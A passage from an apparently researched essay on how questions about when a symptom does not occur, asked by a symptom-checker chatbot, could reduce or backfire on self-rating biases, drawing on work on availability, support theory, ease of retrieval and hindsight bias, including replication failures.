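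Another problem is that people can understand some statements in two ways. Kahneman and Miller's example is "You are shy in the presence of strangers". Most people agree because they are shyer with strangers than with friends, although only a minority are shy compared with other people. Similarly, most people could agree that they drift off in dull meetings, because they concentrate better elsewhere. An absence question reminds them of those better times but gives them no information about how often other people drift off. It may therefore help them estimate how often they have a symptom, but not decide whether that is unusual.

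### Automatic and elaborative counterfactuals

Psychologists mainly cite "Varieties of Counterfactual Thinking" for its distinction between automatic and elaborative counterfactual thinking. Automatic counterfactuals occur to people unprompted, usually after a surprise or a near miss, such as Mr. Tees missing his flight by five minutes. Elaborative counterfactuals are deliberate, as when a historian works out how a war might have gone if one side had developed a weapon earlier. Roese, Sanna and Galinsky (2005) later wrote a chapter on automaticity and control in counterfactual thinking, *The mechanics of imagination*.

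Someone who answers a chatbot's counterfactual question is doing elaborative counterfactual thinking. This kind of thinking starts deliberately, but the rest of the process may not be careful enough to correct a first impression. The historian, for example, chooses the question but may still fill in the story with whatever comes to mind easily. The distinction also has limited relevance to the absence question, which people answer by recalling times when the symptom did not occur.

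### "What you see is all there is"

In his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman used the phrase "what you see is all there is" for people's tendency to build the most coherent story they can from the information in mind, without allowing for what is missing. Their confidence depends more on how well the story fits together than on how much evidence supports it. A few facts may even fit together better than a fuller set.

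One of his examples comes from a 1996 study by Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Tversky. Participants read about legal disputes and predicted how a jury would decide. Some saw only one side's arguments and knew it. They could easily have worked out what the other side would say, but they still favored the side they had read and were more confident than participants who had read both. Asking them to assess the strength of the opposing case reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

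After the posts and the questionnaire, the ADHD reader has in effect seen only evidence of frequent lapses. If people don't allow for missing evidence, the obvious remedy is to supply it, which is the purpose of asking when a symptom does not occur. Zhang and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that people overlook experiences in which the disorder did not occur.

The remedy has limits. The reader may recall two good afternoons and build an equally coherent but equally incomplete story about having no difficulties. If good hours are hard to recall, the reader might conclude from that difficulty that there were few. The legal study also suggests that people who have to supply the missing side themselves may only partly correct the imbalance.

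### Kahneman's doubts about self-correction

According to Starmer and Sugden (2025), Kahneman saw the study of intuitive judgment as his main research program. He was much more confident in describing errors than in teaching people to avoid them. Kahneman recalled in his Nobel lecture that his first paper with Tversky examined the mistakes researchers made in casual statistical judgments despite their statistical training.

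In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman wrote that his intuitions were still about as prone to overconfidence as before he began studying the subject. He thought he had mainly become better at recognizing situations where errors were likely. People can slow down when they recognize such a situation, but when they feel confident in a first impression, they rarely have any sign that it might be wrong. He had more hope for organizations, because they can require people to follow a procedure.

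Kahneman recommended the premortem, an exercise in imagination devised by the psychologist Gary Klein. A group about to adopt a plan imagines that a year has passed and the plan has failed disastrously, and each member writes a short history of the failure. Kahneman considered this a partial remedy for overoptimism because it makes doubts acceptable in a group that has started to agree and encourages people to look for threats they had not considered. The imagined failure is useful mainly for the information it brings out, and imagining it vividly does not make it more probable.

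Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein focus on procedures in their 2021 book *Noise*. They recommend "decision hygiene", which they compare to washing one's hands without knowing which germs are present. They advise people to break a judgment into parts, assess each separately and delay their overall impression until the end. They advise groups to collect independent judgments before discussing them. To counter biases, they suggest appointing an observer with a checklist, since other people's biases are easier to spot than one's own.

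An absence question that a chatbot asks about every reported symptom fits this advice fairly well, because the user does not need to suspect a bias or remember to correct it. But *Noise* is mainly concerned with unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree, and the chatbot experiment is less encouraging on that measure. Changes in ratings varied much more among people who answered absence questions than among people who used the plain chatbot. A procedure that lowers the average error but makes individual answers more variable may not help the person using it.

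### Two accounts of why a prompt might work

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations without separating them. One is that their questions reduced the bias by leading people to put in more mental effort. The other is that the absence question broadened the range of situations people considered. The "switch account" is that a prompt works by moving people from fast System 1 thinking to deliberate System 2 thinking. The "content account" is that it works by bringing missing evidence to mind, however people are thinking. The two accounts lead to different predictions.

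| | Switch account | Content account |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | People who think harder should show less bias | Effort should matter only for finding the evidence, so ready-made evidence should work too |
| Time pressure | Rushing people should remove most of the benefit | Rushing people should do little harm once the evidence is in mind |
| Other judgments | The benefit should carry over to unrelated judgments made soon afterward | The benefit should extend only to judgments that use the same evidence |
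| Choice of question | Any question that makes people think carefully should help | Asking about lapses and asking about good concentration should have opposite effects |

Both accounts could be partly right, since people may need deliberate effort to search their memories, and what they find may then influence them. A prompt might also make people more open to alternatives in general, which psychologists have tested with counterfactual stories about unrelated events.

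The effort scores in the chatbot experiment cannot show which account is correct. One of the two effort questions asked how much mental activity, such as "remembering" and "searching", the task had required. People who searched their memories for good afternoons would therefore report more effort under either account. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether ratings rose least among the people who reported the most effort.

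The results from the evidence chatbot are slightly more informative. It pressed people for details of their lapses, which on a simple content account should have made lapses even more available and raised the ratings. Instead, ratings rose by about as little as they did with the plain chatbot. This supports the switch account only weakly, because the groups were small. Asking for details might also have supplied useful content. For example, someone who says they "always" lose things but can then recall only one lost umbrella has learned something about the symptom.

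Researchers could adapt the two-week phone test suggested earlier to distinguish the content account from the switch account. After participants read the posts, one group would see a list of their own good hours, a second would be asked to think carefully about every answer, and a third would get no help. If the content account is right, the list should bring ratings closer to the phone reports even when people have to answer quickly. If the switch account is right, careful thinking should bring them closer even when nobody mentions good hours.

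### Criticisms of the two systems

The switch account also depends on dividing the mind into two systems, a division that many psychologists dispute. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that the features assigned to each system do not reliably occur together, and David Melnikoff and John Bargh made a similar case in 2018. A skilled typist, for example, types intentionally but finds each key without conscious thought, so typing does not fit neatly into either system. If effort, slowness and accuracy do not always occur together, evidence that people tried harder does not show that they stopped using a heuristic.

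Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defended a narrower version in 2013. They preferred the term "two types of processing" and defined the deliberate type by its use of working memory, the limited capacity for holding and manipulating information. In their view, deliberate thinking is often slow, but slowness doesn't define it, and it can still produce wrong answers. Kahneman called the two systems fictitious characters and used them mainly as a convenient way to describe mental activity.

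Experiments that Bence Bago and Wim De Neys published in 2017 challenge the idea that correct answers usually come from slow thinking correcting a wrong intuition. The researchers gave people reasoning problems in which an intuitive answer conflicted with logic or probability. Participants first answered against a tight deadline while remembering a visual pattern, which left little room for deliberation, and then answered again in their own time. Most of those whose final answer was right had already been right the first time.

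These problems had definite answers, and rating one's own symptoms may work differently. But if quick judgments can be accurate when people have the right information in mind, a short question about when a symptom does not occur could help without feeling like hard work. That would matter to designers of symptom checkers, since some people found Zhang and colleagues' chatbots slow.

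## How the question changes what people remember

On the content account, an absence question helps by reminding people of occasions they would otherwise have overlooked, so its benefit depends on how lopsided their memories were. It should make people more accurate if they had remembered mostly lapses, but less accurate if their memories already gave a fair picture.

### A model of the memory search

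When the ADHD reader sees "How often do you lose concentration?", they look for occasions that fit the description. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, which means checking whether something is true by looking for cases where it holds. Davies (2003), in *Confirmatory Bias in the Evaluation of Personality Descriptions*, observed it in students who judged how well general personality statements described them. Some of the students had to write down examples for and against each statement, in any order. In three experiments, their first example supported the statement 64% to 74% of the time.

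The reader soon remembers a few lapses and probably stops searching before remembering any hours without one, unless asked when the lapses do not occur.

A simple model shows what this could do to the answer. It is only an illustration, and real people do not calculate this way. Suppose someone has had n₁ occasions with the symptom and n₀ without it, and recalls those with the symptom w times as readily. If they judge by the mix of memories that comes to mind, then

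judged frequency = w × n₁ / (w × n₁ + n₀).

| Lapses in 50 work sessions | True frequency | w | Judged frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.5 | 11% |
| 30 | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| 30 | 60% | 0.5 | 43% |

In the first row, the posts have made lapses four times as easy to recall as good sessions, so the 10 lapses carry as much weight as the 40 good sessions and the reader answers 50%. An absence question that made both equally easy to recall would bring the answer down to the true 20%. If the question made lapses only half as easy to recall as good sessions, the answer would be 11%, which is too low but still much closer to the truth than 50%.

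The person with 30 lapses remembers both kinds equally well and correctly answers 60%. If an absence question lowers w to 0.5, the answer falls to 43%. The question has introduced an error of 17 percentage points, and the answer now wrongly implies that this person has the symptom less than half the time.

In the second case, the question does harm because the person's memory was already balanced, not because they had many lapses. If the posts had raised this person's w to 4, they would have answered 86%, and a question that brought w back to 1 would have corrected them too. But a chatbot cannot observe w. Suppose two people both answer 60%. The first has a true figure of 60%, while the second has a true figure of about 27% and a w of 4. An absence question that makes lapses a quarter as easy to recall, relative to good sessions, would move both answers to 27%, which is right for the second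 person but far too low for the first. The chatbot could not tell the two people apart from their answers, which would be the same before and after the question.

### Why ordinary hours leave few traces

The model's w could be above 1 even before anyone reads a post, because people tend to pay less attention to what is absent. People and other animals learn a rule more easily when it depends on something being present rather than missing, which is called the feature-positive effect. Tufts University's *CONCEPTS* describes a class exercise in which students choose between two number stimuli and immediately learn whether they were right. The vast majority work out the rule within ten trials when the correct choice is the one with a particular element, but almost nobody works it out within 20 when the correct choice is the one without it.

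One explanation is that most things are absent most of the time, so an occurrence is usually more informative than a non-occurrence. Someone who concentrates well in four sessions out of five has more reason to notice the fifth. Noticing the exception only becomes a problem when the person has to estimate how common it is.

Omission neglect, the failure to notice that a set of possibilities is incomplete, is closely related to Kahneman's "what you see is all there is." *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* (Maule and Maule, 2016) cites research by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues on diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. People were poor at judging whether the diagrams were complete and were insensitive to missing information.

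In Rassin (2014), *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, telling people that the solution to a puzzle might lie in something being absent reduced the effect. That is encouraging for absence questions, although searching one's own past is different from solving a puzzle in plain view, because the reader has to remember the good sessions before they can use them.

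The wording may matter too. Some absences imply that something else is present, as a shape that is not red must have another color. In experiments with abstract materials, people gave absences more of their due weight when the features were of this kind and the experimenters also stated how often each one was missing. "When do you not lose concentration?" leaves the reader to picture nothing happening, whereas "When do you read, listen or work without drifting off?" names things that did happen. If the laboratory result carries over, the second wording should bring back more memories.

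Everyday life may add to the imbalance, because people notice the obstacles they have to overcome but can enjoy advantages without giving them much thought. Shai Davidai and Thomas Gilovich called this the headwinds/tailwinds asymmetry and reported seven studies of it in 2016. Democrats and Republicans both claimed that the electoral map worked against them, and football fans paid disproportionate attention to the difficult games on their team's schedule. People also thought their parents had been harder on them than their siblings would admit. Two of the studies traced the pattern to how readily difficulties come to mind, and two others found that a wish to look good could not fully explain it.

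A lapse in concentration is a small obstacle because the reader has to reread the page, whereas good concentration requires no response. However, none of those studies measured symptoms.

*The Privileges We Do and Do Not See* (Smith, Davidai and Gilovich, 2025), a follow-up with seven more studies and 1,526 participants, qualifies the original finding. When people do notice their advantages, they mostly think of help from other people rather than their own traits or circumstances. Someone asked when they concentrate well might therefore remember the colleague who kept them on task before the quiet room. Davidai and Gilovich worked on both sets of studies, and no independent group appears to have replicated the original finding.

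Inattention may also be an exception. People often fail to notice that their mind has wandered, and a daydream with no consequences is as hard to remember as an hour of steady work. Someone who misses many of their own lapses could have a w below 1 without any prompting. An absence question would then lower an answer that was already too low.

### Naming the alternative and spelling it out

Tversky and Koehler proposed a more general account of such judgments in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, compared with an alternative A, is

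P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s stands for support, the total strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The memory model above has the same form, with w × n₁ as the support for lapses and n₀ as the support for good concentration.

Support depends on how detailed a description is. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people generally judge the longer description more probable. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking. The details remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and make the ones they had considered more prominent. People therefore judge a hypothesis more probable when it is unpacked and less probable when its alternative is unpacked.

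Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half the doctors estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, before "none of the above". The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities, a total of 69%. Their estimate for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

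A second test allowed a rough check on accuracy. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a man who had had a heart attack, ranging from death in the hospital to survival for more than ten years. Only one of the four could happen, so the average estimates should have added up to no more than 100%, but they added up to 164%. The average estimate for each outcome was higher than its frequency in the medical literature, so in this case, thinking more about the alternatives would probably have made the doctors more accurate.

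Simply asking about the opposite outcome did not have this effect. The researchers asked 149 medical students about the same patient. Half estimated his chance of surviving the hospital stay, and half estimated his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to nearly 100%, so the wording barely changed their average judgment.

Support theory predicts different effects for the two parts of an absence question. "How often do you keep your concentration?" should change little because it only names the opposite of a lapse. "In what circumstances?" unpacks that opposite by making the reader think of particular circumstances, such as reading in bed, cooking or talking with a friend. Suppose lapses and good concentration each have a support of 40, so the reader estimates that lapses occur 50% of the time. If thinking of particular circumstances raises the support for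 good concentration to 60, the estimate falls to 40 / (40 + 60), or 40%.

However, the theory does not imply that the final rating will be accurate. A longer list of circumstances in which the symptom is absent would lower the rating further, and a list of places where the reader loses concentration would raise it again. A designer who supplied the list would therefore influence the rating by choosing its length. The effect may also be smaller for symptoms than for diagnoses, because Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking distorts judgments of frequency less than judgments of probability.

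Opposite questions also don't always get matching answers. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some pairs of estimates that added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less. The mismatch can be systematic when people answer questions about themselves.

### Questions that bias memory in their own direction

In 1993, Ziva Kunda and colleagues asked some people whether they were happy with their social lives and others whether they were unhappy. According to Davies's summary of the experiments, people tended to think of examples that fitted the question. Those asked whether they had a characteristic were more likely to conclude that they had it than those asked about its opposite. The wording may have made no difference to the medical students because they had all read the same few facts about one patient. People can find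 plenty of evidence in their own lives for almost any description of themselves, so the wording can affect which evidence they recall.

In a 1981 study, Russell Fazio and colleagues asked people questions designed to bring out either introverted or extraverted events in their lives. People's views of themselves and their social behavior both shifted in the direction of the questions. In a later experiment, the shift in self-perception persisted after participants interacted with someone who was acting introverted or extraverted, although that person's manner also influenced them.

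The main objection to asking when a symptom does not occur is that it would replace one bias with its opposite. If "Do you lose concentration?" makes people overrate their lapses by bringing lapses to mind, then "When do you keep it?" should make them overrate their concentration for the same reason.

In one of Davies's experiments, 85 students rated how accurately 13 vague statements described them, on a scale from 1 to 10. The statements' true accuracy was unknown. The average rating was 7.06 among students who listed no examples, 7.70 among those who listed only examples that fitted, and 5.96 among those who listed only examples that did not fit.

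Davies then used descriptions with a known source. About four weeks after 102 students completed a personality questionnaire, half read descriptions based on their results and half read descriptions based on those results reversed. Averaged over both kinds, listing only counterexamples lowered ratings from 6.10 to 5.33. A lower rating is an improvement for a reversed description but a new error for a genuine one. When asked, students fairly easily found evidence against genuine descriptions and for reversed ones, producing an average of 2.16 counterexamples per genuine statement and 2.45 examples per reversed statement.

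A question can also influence people without changing what they remember. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argued that people who hear a leading question may assume that the questioner has grounds for asking it. If a chatbot asks when a symptom does not occur, someone might therefore take the question as evidence that they don't have the symptom.

### Asking both questions

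One way to answer the objection is to ask for both kinds of memory. In Davies's first two experiments, students who listed examples for and against each statement gave almost the same ratings as students who listed nothing (7.15 and 7.06 in the first, 6.16 and 6.10 in the second). Asking both questions therefore avoided the new bias, but it did not correct any tendency students already had to overrate how well the statements fitted them.

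The order of the prompts mattered in Davies's last experiment. Eighty-eight students answered 12 yes-or-no questions from a scale of neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed. Before answering, two of the three groups spent 90 seconds listing thoughts that supported "yes" and 90 seconds listing thoughts that supported "no", in one order or the other.

| Order of listing | Thoughts supporting "yes" | Thoughts supporting "no" | Neuroticism score |
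|---|---|---|---|
| No listing | – | – | 5.97 |
| "Yes" first | 3.19 | 1.87 | 6.33 |
| "No" first | 2.10 | 2.56 | 4.69 |

Davies attributes the difference to output interference, in which recalling some things makes related things harder to recall. Students who began with reasons for "no" then found fewer reasons for "yes". Those who began with "yes" scored about the same as students who listed nothing, presumably because people start with supporting evidence anyway. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, since each list had its own time limit.

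Zhang and colleagues' chatbot asked about a symptom first and then asked when it was absent, the order that made little difference in Davies's study. That order may help explain why the chatbot's estimated advantage over the plain version was so small. The comparison is loose because Davies's students, unlike Zhang's participants, had not just read material that made one kind of memory unusually prominent.

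Asking the absence question first should have a stronger effect, and in some cases that effect is an improvement. In *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007) studied people's tendency to be more impatient when deciding whether to delay something than when deciding whether to speed it up. The tendency disappeared when participants listed their reasons in the reverse of their natural order. This was an improvement because people should show equal patience in equivalent choices, however the choices are described. There is no such standard for the neuroticism scores, so 4.69 may be no more accurate than 5.97.

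A designer could ask half of all users the absence question first and the other half the symptom question first. This would balance the average across users, but each person would still get only one order, and the two orders in Davies's experiment differed by 1.64 points on a 12-point scale. Asking everyone for three lapses and three good sessions would also hide how often lapses happen, because someone who loses concentration in 10 sessions out of 50 would give the same number of examples as someone who loses it in 40.

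Letting people list as many supporting and contradicting examples as they can preserves more information. When Davies's students did this, 61% of their examples for genuine descriptions were supporting, compared with 46% for reversed descriptions. The examples they recalled therefore gave some indication of which descriptions were true, but only a weak one.

Instead of asking for either kind, a chatbot could ask the reader to go through their last five work sessions and say what happened in each. This cues sessions regardless of how they went, which in the model should bring w closer to 1. Five sessions is a small sample, though. If someone loses concentration in 20% of sessions, and sessions are independent, the chance of no lapses in the last five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Going back over 20 sessions would reduce that chance to about 1%, but few people could remember them all.

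## When finding counterexamples feels difficult

Suppose a chatbot asks the ADHD reader for ten times last month when they concentrated well. They think of three quickly and a fourth after a minute, but can't think of any more. These four examples are evidence against having the symptom often. But the reader may also think, "If I really concentrated well that often, this wouldn't be so hard", and become more certain that they have a problem.

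People therefore get two kinds of evidence from recall, the examples themselves and how easy it felt to find them, which psychologists call ease of retrieval. The more examples people are asked for, the more likely the two are to conflict. Tversky and Kahneman's test with famous names could not separate them, because people recalled more of those names and presumably also found them easier to recall.

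### Six examples or twelve

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) tested the two kinds of evidence against each other in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*. They asked 40 women at a German university to describe 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, or 6 or 12 when they had behaved unassertively. In pretests, most people had easily produced eight or nine examples but found it very difficult to produce more than ten. After describing the occasions, the women rated their assertiveness on 10-point scales.

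The women who described 12 assertive occasions rated themselves less assertive than those who described 6, averaging 5.2 compared with 6.3. If only the examples mattered, describing more of them should have raised the ratings. Unassertive examples had the opposite effect, with women averaging 6.2 after describing 12 and 5.2 after describing 6. With only about ten women per group, the pattern fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant in a second experiment with 158 students.

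People asked for 12 examples might run out of good ones, so the researchers had judges rate the last two examples from some of the lists in the second experiment. The judges rated the last examples on the longer lists at least as clear as those on the shorter ones.

In a third experiment, 78 women listened to meditation music while they recalled their examples. The researchers told some that the music helped people remember assertive occasions and others that it helped people remember unassertive ones. A woman struggling to find 12 assertive occasions could therefore blame the music if she believed it favored unassertive memories. When women could not attribute the ease or difficulty of the task to the music, they rated their assertiveness at 5.6 on average after recalling 6 assertive examples and 4.5 after 12. When they could, the order reversed, with averages of 3.9 after 6 examples and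 4.8 after 12. These women apparently relied on the examples they recalled rather than on how hard recall felt. The groups were again tiny, so the individual averages are rough, but the overall reversal was significant.

### Judging the risk of heart disease

*When Thinking Feels Difficult* (Schwarz, 2005) describes the closest parallel to symptom ratings, a 1998 experiment by Alexander Rothman and Norbert Schwarz. Male undergraduates recalled either three or eight things they did that raised their risk of heart disease, or three or eight that lowered it, and then rated their own risk.

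Men with no family history of heart disease judged their risk by how hard the recall task felt. Those who recalled eight risky behaviors rated their risk lower than those who recalled three. Those who recalled eight protective behaviors rated their risk higher than those who recalled three, and also expressed a strong intention to change their habits. Men with a family history instead felt more at risk after recalling eight risky behaviors than after recalling three, and safer after recalling eight protective behaviors than after recalling three.

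Schwarz attributes the difference to how much was at stake. People use ease as a shortcut when they have little reason to think hard, and men whose relatives had heart disease had good reason to think hard. However, family history can't be randomly assigned, and these men may also have thought about their habits before, which would have made eight examples less difficult to list.

An absence question resembles the request for protective behaviors, since both ask for reassuring evidence. On Schwarz's account, a casual reader of ADHD posts who has to find many good afternoons could end up more worried, while a reader who is already seriously concerned would weigh the afternoons themselves. Later research gives this distinction only mixed support. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined the available experiments in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* and found that people relied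 less on ease when researchers made them process information more deeply. But the effect was slightly larger among people who were more personally involved in the topic, whereas Schwarz's account predicts a smaller one.

### Imagining other outcomes in hindsight

The main test of whether this difficulty can undermine a debiasing prompt comes from research on hindsight bias, people's tendency to overstate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. Researchers can measure the bias by comparing their judgments with those of people who don't know the outcome. The usual remedy is to think of reasons things might have turned out differently.

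Early studies found that considering alternative outcomes reduced hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were less biased about the results of scientific experiments when they considered how the opposite result could have come about. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) had neuropsychologists read a case history and found that those who gave reasons for each possible diagnosis were less swayed by knowing the right one.

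The best-known evidence that the remedy can backfire comes from Lawrence Sanna and his collaborators, and it calls for more caution than usual. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports that Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012, after another psychologist reported odd statistical patterns in his data. Journals have retracted eight of his papers, including one on subjective ease in judgments of the past. The hindsight experiments described here are not among them.

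In one experiment in *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002), 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Most also read that one side had won, the British for some and the Gurkhas for others. The researchers asked some of these students to list either 2 or 10 thoughts about how the other side could have won. Every student then estimated how likely they would have thought one side was to win if they had not known the result. Students who had been told a winner made this estimate for that side.

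| Group | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48.3% |
| Knew who won, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Knew who won, asked for 2 thoughts | 54.3% |
| Knew who won, asked for 10 thoughts | 68.0% |

Knowing the outcome raised the estimate by about 10 percentage points. Asking for 10 thoughts added another 10, so the prompt meant to reduce the bias doubled it. The students asked for 10 thoughts found the task harder than those asked for 2, and students who found it harder gave higher estimates. Those asked for 10 produced only 8.8 on average, and falling short may also have led them to think the other side had few ways to win.

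Asking for 2 thoughts did not reliably help. The estimate was 3.9 points lower than among students who listed nothing, but the published figures imply a 95% interval from roughly 4 points worse to 12 points better, which includes both no benefit and complete removal of the bias. Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007) nevertheless wrote in a later review, *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, that listing a few reasons had reduced the bias in this research.

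In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Small tried to change how difficult thinking felt without changing the number of thoughts. They had some participants furrow their brows, which makes a task feel more effortful. Participants who furrowed their brows judged the war's actual outcome more likely if they were listing five ways it could have ended differently, and less likely if they were listing reasons for the actual outcome.

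In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), Sanna and Schwarz tested what happens when people can blame the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. The day before the 2000 US presidential election, participants predicted that Al Gore would win the popular vote by around 5 percentage points. After Gore conceded, participants who only recalled their predictions remembered a lead of 0.58 points. Others first listed 12 ways Gore could have won and remembered a lead of 0.61, so listing them neither helped nor backfired. A third group also listed 12 ways, but then read that only people with a good knowledge of politics might be able to complete such a difficult task. They remembered predicting a lead of 7.52 points but had predicted 4.71. They no longer treated the difficulty as evidence against a Gore win, but they relied so heavily on their pro-Gore thoughts that they overshot.

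Listing even a few opposing reasons could overcorrect a biased judgment. In *Integrating Temporal Biases* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2004), 227 psychology students rated their chance of success in an exam before taking it, or rated afterward what they would have predicted. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed no thoughts averaged 8.2 on an 11-point scale. Afterward, students who did well and listed nothing averaged 9.5, overestimating the earlier average by 1.3 points. Those who did well but first listed three reasons why they might have failed averaged 6.7, underestimating it by 1.5 points. Among students who did poorly, listing three reasons for success made almost no difference (6.7, compared with 6.6 for those who listed nothing).

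Research that did not involve Sanna offers some support. Schwarz and colleagues report in the 2007 review that Kathryn Kadous and colleagues gave professional market analysts a company's plans and asked for 0, 2 or 12 ways in which the plans might fail. Analysts became less optimistic after listing 2 but not after being asked for 12. The longer task cancelled the benefit, a weaker result than making the bias worse. In *Belief perseverance* (2010), the psychologist Steffen Nestler also used two experiments to apply the comparison between few and many reasons to belief perseverance, people's tendency to keep believing something after its original support has gone.

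Schwarz and colleagues argue that ease of retrieval explains why attempts to reduce hindsight bias have had mixed results. They quote a 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues, which concluded that such efforts "have generally been unsuccessful". But few of the earlier studies recorded how hard people found the task, so the explanation remains largely untested. It also needs to account for a study of car experts in which more arguments against a price went with a larger correction.

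### Does the effect replicate?

The doubts extend well beyond Sanna's work. Weingarten and Hutchinson analyzed 582 results from 263 studies that asked people for few or many examples. In conditions meant to reproduce the standard effect, the average correlation for judgments directly related to the examples was 0.253, or a difference between groups of about half a standard deviation. Adjusting for journals' tendency to publish successful studies reduced the correlation to between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the method, or about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

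In studies that measured how easy recall felt, that feeling accounted for only about half of the effect, possibly because a long search also brings conflicting examples to mind. Someone trying to recall a ninth good afternoon may also remember several bad ones. The question would then backfire because of what they remembered, not how the search felt.

In *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argued that even the adjusted estimates are too high. When he gave large studies more weight, added newer ones and counted one main result per study, the average effect fell to almost exactly zero. His method assumes that small studies find larger effects mainly because researchers publish selectively, but small laboratory studies might also use more effective procedures.

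The large replications support Schimmack's view. David Yeager and colleagues repeated the assertiveness experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,325 people and found no significant effect. Schimmack says the other 11 experiments in that project replicated, so poor methods are unlikely to explain the result. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) also found no effect on assertiveness ratings in a replication with 661 people.

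Schwarz replied to a related post, Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), that the theory concerns how difficult the task feels, not the number of examples, so the size of the effect will vary with the topic and the people. That is a fair point about studies in which listing more examples does not feel harder. But in three of the four studies by Groncki and colleagues, the number of examples requested did affect how difficult people found the task, and their judgments still did not change accordingly.

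Schimmack's post also shows that all nine of Sanna's effects in the meta-analysis exceeded one standard deviation, far above what other researchers typically found. The figures from the war experiment imply a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations between students asked for 2 thoughts and those asked for 10. Schwarz wrote that he had not been present when Sanna ran the experiments but had no reason to doubt that the patterns would replicate.

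Researchers are still testing ease of retrieval in other settings. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (2025), examined its role in how people come to like things they have seen paired with something pleasant. *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) concerns whether people believe headlines. Neither paper deals with symptoms. The failed replications concern ratings of one's own personality, which are probably closer to symptom ratings than guesses about a nineteenth-century war are. The backfire effect is a risk worth testing for when designing prompts, but it is not an established result.

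### When difficulty is good evidence

If ease of recall does influence people, an absence question should reassure someone with a rare symptom, who can easily think of symptom-free occasions. Someone whose symptom is nearly constant should struggle to think of any, which could strengthen their belief. This would not necessarily be a mistake, because the difficulty may accurately reflect how few good days they have had. Difficulty is misleading when it comes from something other than frequency, such as being asked for many examples.

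The table below shows how this could work for two people over a 30-day month, assuming both judge partly by how easy the search feels.

| | Asked for 2 symptom-free days | Asked for 10 symptom-free days |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom on 3 days | 27 days to choose from. The task feels easy, and the rating falls. | 27 days to choose from, but ordinary days are hard to remember. The task may feel hard, and the rating may rise too high. |
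| Symptom on 27 days | 3 days to choose from, but they stand out. The task may feel easy, and the rating may fall too low. | 3 days to choose from. The task is impossible, and the rating stays high. |

Asking for two good days could falsely reassure someone who is nearly always affected, because both may come to mind quickly and suggest that there were many more. Asking for ten could alarm someone who is rarely affected. No single number suits both people, and a chatbot could not choose the right one without already knowing how often the person is affected, which is what the question is meant to find out.

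Difficulty finding counterexamples can also mislead people when the symptom involves memory. If a chatbot asks when someone does not forget things and no examples come to mind, the person may take that as another sign of forgetfulness. In *The Role of Ease of Retrieval and Attribution in Memory Judgments*, Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) found that people asked to recall 12 childhood events were more likely than those asked to recall 4 to conclude that they could not remember large parts of their childhood, although they had just recalled three times as many events. Schimmack, despite his general skepticism, lists judgments about memory among the few areas where the effect may be real.

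Ease of retrieval might also help explain why changes in ratings varied so much among users of Zhang and colleagues' absence chatbot. Those who easily thought of symptom-free occasions might have lowered their ratings, while those who struggled might have raised them. Zhang and colleagues measured overall mental effort but not how hard the absence questions were to answer, so this cannot be tested with their data.

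### How many occasions to request

Zhang and colleagues' chatbot asked about frequency and circumstances without setting a number, which is probably safer than demanding 10 examples because people left to themselves tend to stop searching before it becomes difficult. If a prompt needs a number, 2 or 3 is the most defensible choice, because students in the exam study found it easy to list 3 thoughts and hard to list 12, and the market analysts benefited from listing 2. The main reasons to keep the number small are to avoid a possible harm and save time, since listing 2 thoughts was not clearly better than listing none in the war experiment.

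When a search becomes difficult depends on the topic and the person. Women in the assertiveness pretests easily produced eight or nine examples, but eight was meant to be hard for the men thinking about their hearts. Schwarz mentions that women in his early studies found it easier than men to report five examples of a partner's behavior. A designer would need to test the question for each symptom, preferably with both people who have it often and people who rarely do. The prompt should also allow "I can't think of any" as an answer, instead of pressing for more.

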